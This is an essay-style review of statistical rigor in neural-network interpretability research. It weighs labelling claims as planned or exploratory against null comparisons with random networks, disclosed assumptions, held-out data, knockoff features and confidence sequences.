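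The label "planned" can be useful even when it is rare. If only one claim in 20 is planned, calling the other 19 "exploratory" will hardly change what a reader believes about them, but the "planned" label will make that one claim stand out. Authors would then have a reason to plan at least one test of their main claim.

But the objection is still partly right. The chance that the best of ten unrelated features reaches a z-score of 4 is about 0.03%, but for the best of 16,384 it is about 40%. Both claims would be labelled "exploratory". Wicherts and colleagues write that readers should judge such evidence "in the context of the size and breadth of the explorations". The label alone doesn't give that context, so it would need to come with a search record stating how many components, prompts and analyses the researchers examined and how they chose the ones they reported. Vaccaro's pilot-history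 field is closer to such a record than the field for declaring an analysis exploratory.

Lange and colleagues suggest treating research as a continuum from pure exploration to strict confirmation, and reporting where a study falls on it. This could distinguish a quick look through a dictionary from a search with a planned correction and a held-out test. Papers would still need to report the numbers, because two researchers could place the same study at different points.

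### Whether careful readers need to be told

Experienced readers may already assume that an interpretability claim came out of a search. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, mostly in mechanistic interpretability, advises readers and authors to distrust exploratory results unless p is below 0.001, because the number of possible hypotheses is so large. If every reader already assumed a search, labels would give them no new information.

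Yet Nanda also tells authors to track which results they obtained before formulating a claim and which after, since confirmed predictions are more impressive. A reader can't apply a stricter standard to exploratory results without knowing which ones they are. Someone who assumes that everything is exploratory will judge a real prediction too harshly, such as the first researcher's claim about legal texts.

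General suspicion also doesn't help readers judge how much to doubt a particular finding. The 0.001 threshold is strict enough for a search of ten features, but in a search of 16,384, about 16 unrelated features would pass by chance. A reader can correct for the size of the dictionary if the paper gives it, but even an experienced reader can't correct for prompt sets and scoring rules that the authors tried and left out. For simulation studies, where data are also easy to generate, *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study* (2026), a preprint announced by the University of Marburg, argues that the main benefit of preregistration is to reduce uncertainty about which conditions researchers considered and why.

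Publishing the code is of limited help because, as Vaccaro points out, it lets others reproduce the final analysis but doesn't reveal what the researchers tried first. Readers could look for other specifications themselves, but reviewers have deadlines, and the authors already know which ones they tried. In statistics, even specialists who went looking for exploratory findings, Lange and colleagues, find it difficult to assess which published findings are exploratory.

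Nanda also gives an example showing that labelling a claim as planned doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Before the key evidence came in, he worked out which algorithm a small network would learn, and he felt very confident. His predictions came true, and readers could have trusted that he hadn't fitted his explanation to those results, but later researchers found that the network was using a different algorithm.

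## The case for disclosing assumptions and null comparisons instead

Nanda's predictions about his small network came true, but he was wrong about the algorithm. A fully planned test can pass without supporting the explanation behind it.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 influential neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing neurons chosen on these questions also reduced the preference by 24% on ten new ones. A researcher could have registered that second experiment in advance and reported a successful planned test of the claim that these neurons hold knowledge about capitals. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those they take on other capital questions,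 instead of zeros, the preference hardly changed. The neurons' activations are nearly constant across the questions, so there is no sign that they carry information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

People who worry most about cases like this think that what the evidence can rule out matters more than when a researcher formed the hypothesis. They want papers to state the assumptions that connect a result to an explanation, and to compare the result with one from a system where the explanation can't be true. Two position papers make the main case for this, though neither argues against labelling claims as planned or exploratory.

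### From a dead salmon to a random language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging experiment. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations, asked it what the people were feeling, and compared each voxel's signal during the photographs and during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels seemed to respond. When the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, none did, even at a looser threshold of 0.25.

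Planning would not have prevented the false positives. The experiment had one comparison, photographs against rest, and used a common threshold. Bennett and colleagues could have registered both beforehand and still found their 16 voxels, because the threshold was not corrected for the number of voxels tested.

The AI version uses BERT, a language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers fed it 300 texts from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over each text. They searched every layer for directions in the activations that correlated with the label. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05, even though a network with random weights has learned nothing about films. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and it did better than guessing.

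*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the easy case, because a correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations. A larger experiment with 1,000 texts was harder to dismiss, because probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, and no correction would change that. But probes on 100 random versions of BERT also did well, and the trained model's score was not significantly higher than theirs at any layer. This is probably because even a random network gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, so a probe can learn to tell a text containing "awful" from one containing "wonderful".

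### Four ways for an explanation to fail

The same paper sorts such problems into four failure modes. Estimation error covers results that depend on the particular sample, random seed or settings, and includes missing corrections for multiple comparisons. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the kind the researcher allowed fits the model badly, as might happen when someone looks for a single feature behind a behaviour that depends on many. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between the measure and the claim. For example, a paper might report that a network computes sentiment because a probe can read sentiment from its activations, although the probe shows only that the information is there.

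To make these precise, the paper defines an interpretability task by three choices. The researcher chooses a set of queries about the network, such as what it would output if someone ablated a certain head, and decides how much weight each query gets. The researcher also chooses which explanations are admissible (all circuits below a certain size, perhaps) and how to measure error. The overall error of an explanation e is then

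L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))]

where q(C) is the network's real answer to query q, Sₑ(q) is the answer that e predicts, D measures the gap between the two, and E is the average over the queries. The best explanation is the one with the lowest L. If even that is high, the task is misspecified. If several explanations tie for the lowest, the task isn't identifiable, and more data of the same kind won't break the tie.

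A toy network from the paper's appendix shows how circuits can tie. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose researchers ask only what the network outputs for each input, and test a circuit by setting every unit outside it to 0. The circuits containing only A, only B, and both units all get every answer right. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't break the tie, because the A-only and B-only circuits are the same size. A researcher who preregistered the A-only circuit, with a perfect score as the criterion, would have passed despite the tie.

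An extra intervention can distinguish these circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the B-only circuit predicts 0. The same intervention on B rules out the A-only circuit, which leaves the circuit with both units. It was easy to see which intervention would work here, but finding one in a large network is an open problem.

### Ties in trained networks

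Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for equally good explanations of networks small enough to check every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced its behaviour, and the researchers could interpret each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Preferring sparser circuits did not single one out. Networks trained on several tasks had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, so these results may overstate the problem for language models, which perform many tasks.

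Language models provide some evidence too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could do the indirect object identification (IOI) task alone, with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier set. They found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time. Removing either set from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. This suggests that the full model uses both sets, although removing more than a thousand connections could do damage for other reasons. The sets were also tested alone with everything else set to zero, so it is unclear how much they reveal about the intact model.

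Mahale also found different circuits when varying the analysis or the prompts, as did Makou and colleagues. However, Makou and colleagues found that their circuits did the same computation, so different diagrams need not describe different mechanisms.

The most extreme result concerns interchange interventions, a strict form of patching that tests whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. These require a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can match any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, language models with random weights scored 100% on IOI. Allowing only linear maps avoids this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Readers therefore need to know which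 maps the researcher allowed to interpret a score of 100%, whether or not the test was planned.

A paper that names the heads responsible for a behaviour implies that other heads are not responsible, so if the evidence fits several circuits equally well, the paper should report all of them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not always need to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a model might likewise accept any explanation that lets them do so.

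### What a null comparison can rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. The researcher runs the whole method on the trained network, then on B null versions of it, and counts how many of them, k, score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained network among the candidates. If it were no different from the B null networks, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1). That is also the smallest p-value the test can give, about 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100. The test is valid for any B, but a larger B makes smaller p-values possible.

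The test can also account for the size of a feature search. If a researcher compares the top feature out of 16,384 with the top feature from each null run, every null run includes a search of the same size, so the p-value already allows for the luck of picking the best. (Correcting for 16,384 separate tests instead would require at least 327,679 null runs for any feature to pass.) Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen apply the same principle when they take the largest difference from each of 200 random groupings. But the null runs have to repeat everything the researcher tried. If they repeat only the final prompt set and scoring rule, the p-value will be too low, and a reader would need a record of the search to notice.

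Null comparisons have already changed how researchers view some standard scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. They labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder with the usual automatic methods, and in many settings the trained and random models got similar scores. A researcher who predicted that most features would get good labels could therefore have been right even about an untrained network. The features did differ, since those from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

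In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder instead, freezing some of its parts at or near their random starting values. The partly frozen autoencoder's features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one, and worked about as well for editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). But in *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, autoencoders trained on a real language model did significantly better than those trained on a random one on most measures that use labelled data.

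A null comparison can also support a claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Much of this information was already in the vectors for single tokens, before any layer had processed them. But in the final layers, predictions from the trained model were clearly better than those from 100 versions with random layers, so the trained model had learned something about geography beyond what the token vectors contained.

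According to the paper, null comparisons need not take much compute, since several kinds require at most one pass through the model. Kinds that require training autoencoders take much more. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a GPU to train each one, so 20 null versions would take about ten days on one GPU.

### What authors would have to disclose

Besides null comparisons, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that authors specify the behaviour, the queries, the admissible explanations and the error measure. They should report how much error the best explanation leaves, whether other explanations fit equally well, and how much the result varies between seeds, datasets and analysis choices. They should also state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain. They don't have to use the paper's notation, but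 they should be able to explain their choices if a reader asks.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on causal claims, such as the claim that a circuit produces a behaviour. They borrow from econometrics, where authors usually state the conditions under which their data would reveal a cause. They propose that an interpretability paper should say in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should have a numbered section of identification assumptions, with reasons to believe each one. For each core assumption, the paper should include a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a description of what would count against it. It should also discuss how its conclusions would change if key assumptions were false.

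For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, Lin and Liu would want Wang and colleagues to state their assumptions that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu argue that a good patching result doesn't establish any of these assumptions.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and causal abstraction (the matching of networks to algorithms) to show that papers rarely state their identification assumptions. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu don't treat the result as an estimate for the whole field, because they chose the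 papers deliberately and only one person coded them.

A paper can also disclose relevant evidence without a section listing its assumptions. Wang and colleagues reported that when they ablated the Name Mover Heads, other heads took over, which bears directly on whether the circuit has other pathways. Readers would have found this result more easily in a list of assumptions.

The larger check is weaker evidence because its two coders saw only the titles, abstracts, and basic details, such as venue and year, of 30 papers. They found no section on identification assumptions in any of them, but an abstract would seldom mention such a section. The coders agreed 57% of the time on how fully papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take the low kappa as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly,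 but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that nobody can judge disclosure from an abstract.

### Which failures a planned or exploratory label could reduce

Labeling claims as planned or exploratory is most useful against estimation error. If a claim is planned, readers know that the researcher didn't choose it because it happened to score well. Planning could also stop researchers from using the results to decide which comparisons to correct, a practice Bennett and colleagues complained about in the journal version of the salmon study. But a plan can omit the correction altogether, and a planned result from one random seed may still change with another seed.

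Disclosure can help a little with misspecification by making it harder to lower the standard unnoticed. Yavuz first counted a subset of the 12 neurons as effective if it removed half of the model's preference for the right answer. None of the 4,096 subsets did. Yavuz then lowered the threshold to half of the whole group's effect, which is only about 14% of the preference, and found between 15 and 306 minimal effective subsets per question. Had Yavuz not reported this change, readers might have thought the neurons accounted for much more of the model's behaviour than they did.

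Labeling a hypothesis as planned or exploratory does almost nothing to resolve non-identifiability, because the A-only circuit passes its test whether or not anyone planned the test. A plan could name the rival circuits and an intervention to separate them, but the intervention would separate them just as well if the researcher thought of it later.

The label "planned" could even worsen a mismatch between measure and claim. It describes the test, but readers may also give credit to an explanation that the test didn't address, such as the idea that Yavuz's neurons hold knowledge about capitals. Readers could use a public plan to check whether the claim had changed since the researcher wrote the plan, but that check wouldn't catch a claim that was mismatched from the start.

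A label therefore bears mainly on one of the four reasons for failure. Neither position paper counts how many published claims failed for each reason, so timing could still be a major problem in practice. If most of the failed claims were chance findings picked from large searches, the label would address the most common failure, even though non-identifiability is harder to fix.

### Whether exploratory work is exempt

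Defenders of labels can reply with good reason that disclosing assumptions and null comparisons seems to require a label too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework, on the grounds that such work generates hypotheses instead of testing them. Readers therefore need to know whether a paper is exploratory before they can tell whether it should have included null comparisons and an analysis of rival explanations.

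That is right, but the exemption depends on the purpose of the work, not on when the claim arose.

 

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's explanation for the "keys" failures was exploratory because of when it was proposed, but it was a causal claim and needed the same scrutiny as a planned one. If every claim from a search were exempt from that scrutiny, the framework would apply to very little interpretability research, and authors could avoid null comparisons by calling their work exploratory. The authors would serve readers better here by saying whether they are suggesting a hypothesis for others to test or asserting that it is true.

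Timing still matters for null comparisons because researchers have several to choose from. The BERT probes easily beat guessing but not random networks. Yavuz's 12 neurons passed a comparison with random neurons, but replacing their values with values from other questions revealed nothing specific to a question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs overlap heavily between unrelated tasks, so comparing a circuit with another task's circuit is a harder test than comparing it with random components. A researcher who ran both kinds of comparison could report only the one with the more favorable result. To rule that out, readers would need to know which comparisons the researcher ran and whether the researcher chose which to report before seeing the results.

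## The case against grading claims by when they were formed

Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity explained the shift, and physicists count this in its favour even though the observation came first. Some philosophers and psychologists argue more generally that when a hypothesis was formed doesn't determine how well the evidence supports it. If they are right, readers who discount interpretability claims just because researchers formed them after looking at the activations will undervalue the field's discoveries.

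The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicted something surprising could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes should impress only the ignorant. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who predict something usually have a reason to expect it, and that this reason strengthens the hypothesis, whereas a mere guess is no stronger for having been made before the evidence came in.

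### Rubin and Donkin's argument

The psychologists Rubin and Donkin (2022) use this view to argue against preregistration in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*. They start from a rule that defenders of preregistration also accept, which is that a result can't support a hypothesis if it was a reason for proposing that hypothesis. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, for example, couldn't count feature 17,491's high activation on the "keys" failures as a test of the explanation they proposed because of it.

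Rubin and Donkin's next premise is that a late hypothesis can still be tested fairly. One way is to test it against a different result from the one that prompted it, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi did when they ablated the feature. Rubin and Donkin allow both results to come from the same data if they are independent and answer different questions. The other way is to derive the hypothesis from existing theory. A researcher may notice a result, search the literature and find a theory that already implied it. The result prompted the search but isn't one of the theory's premises, so Rubin and Donkin count it as support.

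They add that readers can detect circular reasoning without knowing when a hypothesis was formed, by checking whether the result is one of the reasons given for the hypothesis. They conclude that a test is not weaker merely because it is exploratory.

To show that an exploratory test can be better, they describe a researcher who registers a comparison of men's and women's self-esteem, using a five-question scale. The researcher then finds from the data that one question was badly worded and doesn't fit the other four. The registered test uses all five questions, an unregistered one uses the four good ones, and the two give different results. Readers should believe the unregistered test. An interpretability researcher would be in the same position after registering an ablation that sets activations to zero and then finding that the zeros disrupt the whole model.

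Unplanned tests can also turn up a better explanation. Rubin and Donkin cite a study of whether awe makes people more interested in science. The preregistered analyses fitted the theory, but exploratory ones suggested that awe might have this effect simply because it is a positive emotion. Reviewers can propose such tests once they have seen the results.

The other advantages Rubin and Donkin see in exploratory tests concern bias. Researchers who have made no prediction have less reason to fake data to support one. Those who have publicly committed to a prediction may be slow to give it up. And when a researcher's prediction succeeds by luck, readers may credit the theory behind it. Rubin and Donkin acknowledge that their evidence on commitment doesn't come from studies of scientists, and that they can't say how much the luck problem matters. They claim that some exploratory tests are more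 compelling than some confirmatory ones, not that exploratory tests usually are.

That modest claim is right, but appealing to existing theory will rarely help with features. A theory might imply that some feature in a dictionary responds to legal texts, but it is unlikely to imply which one. If the researcher searches 16,384 features and takes a high score as confirmation, that score may be due to luck. Rubin and Donkin argue that researchers needn't correct for every test in a study, only for the tests that bear jointly on a hypothesis they care about. All 16,384 tests bear jointly on the hypothesis that some feature responds to legal texts, so by this standard the researcher should correct for all of them.

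### What readers can't see

Defenders of preregistration had already given a reason to doubt that readers can do the checking. In *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012) observe that psychologists almost never commit to an analysis before they see the data, so they are tempted to adjust it until it gives the result they want. Such adjustments invalidate the usual interpretation of the statistical tests, and reviewers and readers can hardly tell how many were made. Researchers could give non-circular reasons for a hypothesis and still leave out 14 of the 15 prompt sets they tried.

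Nosek and colleagues (2018), whom Rubin and Donkin quote, warn of circular reasoning, in which researchers draw a hypothesis from data and then judge it by the same data. They think any exploratory result might be circular, though not every one is, whereas a result that came after the hypothesis can't have shaped it. Preregistration lets readers see which results avoid this risk and still leaves researchers free to explore.

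Devezer and colleagues (2021) object, in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, that statistical inference can be valid without preregistration. This objection and the case for preregistration can both be right, because an unregistered test may be valid even though nobody outside the laboratory can tell.

Rubin and Donkin argue that readers can judge the theory, the logic and the methods even if researchers lie about when they formed a hypothesis. This is true of the theory and the logic, but readers will misjudge the statistics if the lie also conceals 16,383 other features. Rubin and Donkin do want researchers to share their data and show how the result changes under other analyses, which would expose some of what a paper leaves out.

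### Timing as a sign of overfitting

Philosophers have tried to explain why prediction seems so impressive if timing doesn't matter in itself. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites them, and predicts heads on the next. Another person names all 100 outcomes before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's prediction for the last toss. Maher explains that this person probably has a reliable method, since the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹.

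The philosopher Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example by making the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. If both people expect the pattern to continue, we have little reason to trust one more than the other. In Maher's version, the early prediction was valuable because it suggested an order in the tosses that nobody could see.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give timing a similar role. Real data contain random error, so a good theory won't fit them perfectly. A theory that fits too closely has probably absorbed some of the error and will predict new data badly, which is called overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Annie had more opportunity to overfit, but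 whether she did depends on how she built the theory.

They measure this with a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model M will predict new data:

log Pr(Data | L(M)) − k

Here L(M) is the version of the model that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A model with ten parameters therefore scores better than a model with one only if its first term is more than 9 higher. If readers can calculate the scores for both theories, it doesn't matter who predicted what. But if they don't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real science resembles either case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

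Akaike's score alone wouldn't account for a search over features, because an explanation that uses one feature has the same number of parameters, k, whether the researcher chose the feature in advance or picked it from 16,384. Readers would also need to know how many features the researcher searched, and the date of the hypothesis is a poor substitute for that number.

Claims formed after seeing the data are not all equally likely to be wrong, as two examples from the philosopher Deborah Mayo show. Someone who averages a class's test scores and then states the average has built the claim entirely from the data, but it could hardly be wrong. However, a study that compared many childhood experiences with many later traits was likely to find some strong correlations by chance, so its search could easily produce false claims.

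### Structure too detailed to be noise

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, the interpretability researchers Olah and Jermyn give another defense of open-ended exploration. Their subject is qualitative research, not when claims were formed, but their argument is relevant to both because nobody can plan to observe something they haven't imagined.

Olah and Jermyn write that researchers in a mature field can test one hypothesis against another because they know which few are plausible. Interpretability researchers don't know this, and still debate whether "feature" is a useful concept. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and testing the listed sources carefully would not have helped. Olah and Jermyn therefore think that the field first has to find out which hypotheses to consider, and that single numbers are too crude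 a guide. When they were training sparse autoencoders, summary statistics made one technique look promising, but inspecting the features showed that this impression was wrong.

They admit that it is very easy to fool oneself this way. Their main safeguard is what they call the signal of structure, a pattern that can't be an artefact of measurement or come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object under study. They compare it to an informal version of statistical significance. When Robert Hooke saw cells through his microscope, the pattern was far too intricate to be noise or a flaw in the lens. They argue that it would have been convincing even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

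If they are right, some discoveries hardly need a record of the search that produced them, much as Moghadasi and Ghaderi's top score was too high for luck to explain well.

Olah and Jermyn's example from neural networks is InceptionV1, an image-recognition model with neurons that respond to curved lines. The weights between these neurons, which set how strongly one affects another, form a pattern that Olah and Jermyn consider too complex to be noise. This is a good case for their rule because the weights are part of the network and stay the same whichever images a researcher shows it. A large search could turn up one unusual weight by luck, but it seems unlikely to turn up a whole orderly arrangement that way. Olah and Jermyn leave room for argument about what the pattern means, so it is much stronger evidence that the structure exists than that any particular explanation of it is correct.

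They contrast this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. Some of these maps look richly structured, but most of that structure comes from the original image.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Text can mislead in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues fed BERT sentences from four collections and read the ones that most activated particular neurons in its final layer. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Someone reading those questions could naturally have called it a song-title neuron.

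In a set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences that most activated one neuron described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection suggested a different label for the same neuron in the same model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then measured how common this was. They showed pairs of annotators ten sentences at a time without revealing how they had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. They also found one in 27 of 33 sets that strongly activated a random direction, which mixes the activations of all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. The patterns are therefore not good evidence that the neurons had learned concepts.

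The patterns arose partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the furthest Quora questions are unlike the furthest sentences from novels. The patterns reflected something real about BERT, but the label "song titles" would have attributed it to neuron 221. The label fails by Olah and Jermyn's own rule because the pattern had another source.

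Preregistering a test of the song-title label on more Quora questions would probably not have caught the mistake. The second collection exposed it immediately. Tian and colleagues' test of autoencoder features could miss the same kind of mistake, because they generated new texts to resemble the old top examples.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some patterns that held across all four collections. For 1.9% of the pairs of common words and neurons, the word became steadily more or less frequent in every collection as the neuron's activation rose, which would almost never happen by chance. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) later described a partial safeguard against the illusion. The researchers studied neurons tied to predicting one particular token, and each set of top examples came from at least two kinds of text. They acknowledge that the illusion could still arise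 if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind.

### Transparent exploration

Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Means to valuable exploration*, accept searching as long as researchers don't hide it. In what they call transparent exploration, researchers try many analyses, disclose them, and use the results to form or change hypotheses. They would even permit p-hacking (varying an analysis until it gives a significant result) if researchers did it openly to find something new. A false claim can also be worth publishing if it leads someone to a better one, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi's failed explanation could.

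Höfler and colleagues value exploration as highly as confirmation, but they don't treat exploratory results as equally well established. They call a claim confirmed only if it has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. For now, they would accept only preregistered analyses as confirmatory, even though this means classing some sound work as exploratory. Rubin and Donkin would instead judge each test by the reasons behind it. Researchers can satisfy both views in practice by withholding the word "confirmed" from an exploratory result and still letting readers judge how convincing it is.

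Lange and colleagues also ask for equally detailed reporting and equally reproducible computation in exploratory and confirmatory research, but they expect a detailed advance protocol mainly for confirmatory work.

For a feature label, the search record should also state which collections the texts came from and how many sets of top examples someone read. Judging from Bolukbasi and colleagues' random sets, someone who read 100 meaningless sets of ten sentences might see a pattern in about 14 of them, and could publish those without mentioning the rest. It would also help to know who read the sets. One of their annotators found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

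## Whether a claim found by search can be confirmed on fresh data

After finding a claim by search, a researcher can write down what it predicts, collect data that played no part in the search, and check whether the prediction holds. "Exploratory" could then describe the claim's status until researchers confirm it or drop it.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how small code-writing models repair their own programs, has an explicit rule for testing unplanned findings on fresh data. In an earlier preregistered experiment, the researchers had noticed two effects they hadn't planned to test, with p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0020. Correcting for all ten comparisons they could have made would have raised these to only about 0.025 and 0.020, but they still treated both effects only as leads. Each lead could go forward to one new preregistered test, which had to exclude the data that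 suggested it. If the lead failed, it could not go forward again.

A ban on second attempts is needed because new data are so easy to get. At the usual significance threshold, a false claim has a 5% chance of passing each new test, so a researcher who keeps retesting it has a better than even chance of at least one pass within 14 attempts.

### Splitting the data

The simplest way to get fresh data is to set some aside. The researcher splits the prompts at random before looking at any activations, then searches one part freely. They then write down the chosen feature, measure and threshold, and run only that test on the other part.

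If researchers search one part of the prompts and test what they find on the other, an unrelated feature has only a 5% chance of passing at p < 0.05, however large the search was. A researcher who tests 20 features this way still has to correct for 20 tests, but this is a much smaller correction than one for 16,384. Splitting the prompts leaves fewer in each part, so the search may miss a weak effect, or the effect may fail the test.

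Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, state what a split into discovery and held-out prompts must assume. Everything that goes into the test, including the autoencoder, the candidate features and the size of any intervention, must come from data independent of the held-out prompts. The held-out prompts must also be independent draws from each task's population of prompts. Guo and colleagues divided 8,828 prompts at random, then removed ten held-out prompts that also occurred in the discovery part. That left 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation. In one analysis they scaled the steering to how much each feature varied on the evaluation prompts. This departed from their assumption about intervention size, and they call those results descriptive.

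The autoencoder has also been fitted to data, which is easy to overlook. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* allows for this by splitting 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the autoencoder, 20% for scoring and selecting features, and 20% for testing the effects of intervening on those features.

A random split can't expose a flaw that both parts share. If Moghadasi and Ghaderi had split their 300 prompts, "the keys" would have appeared in both parts, and feature 17,491 would very likely have predicted failure in both.

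### Knockoff features

Model-X knockoffs let a researcher use the same data both to search and to correct for the search. Enkhbayar used them to look for sentiment-related features in Pythia-70M, a small language model.

Enkhbayar first recorded the model's activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. He then kept the 512 features with the highest average activation out of the dictionary's 32,768. This selection did not use the labels, so it couldn't favour features that happened to match them, but it may have dropped rare features that mattered.

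The next step was to generate a fake partner, called a knockoff, for each feature. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real features, but the program that generates them never sees the sentiment labels. Enkhbayar then trained one classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 real and fake features, and scored each real feature by

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

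If a feature conveys nothing about sentiment beyond what the other features convey, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. Useless features should therefore produce about as many scores below −t as above t. By counting the very negative scores, the researcher can estimate how many of the very positive ones are false. The threshold τ is the smallest t for which

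(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. With q = 0.1, the threshold came out at 0.158 and 129 features passed. For the ratio to be that low, no more than 11 features can have scored −0.158 or below.

The procedure guarantees that the share of false discoveries would average at most 10% over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the share in a single run can exceed 10%. The 10% also describes the whole list, so it is not the error rate for whichever feature the researcher chooses to write about. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 383 features are noise, but some may have a signal too weak to detect.

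The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but an autoencoder's features are often exactly zero and usually can't be negative. One of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of the sentences. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and repeating the analysis with shuffled sentiment labels would help test it. Every discovery would then be false, so the procedure should produce no discoveries at least 90% of the time.

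### Tests that allow repeated looks

Researchers often run a hundred prompts, look at the result, and decide whether to run more. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they look once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If they check it repeatedly and stop when the result looks good, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces the interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each prompt. There is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the researcher can stop whenever they like.

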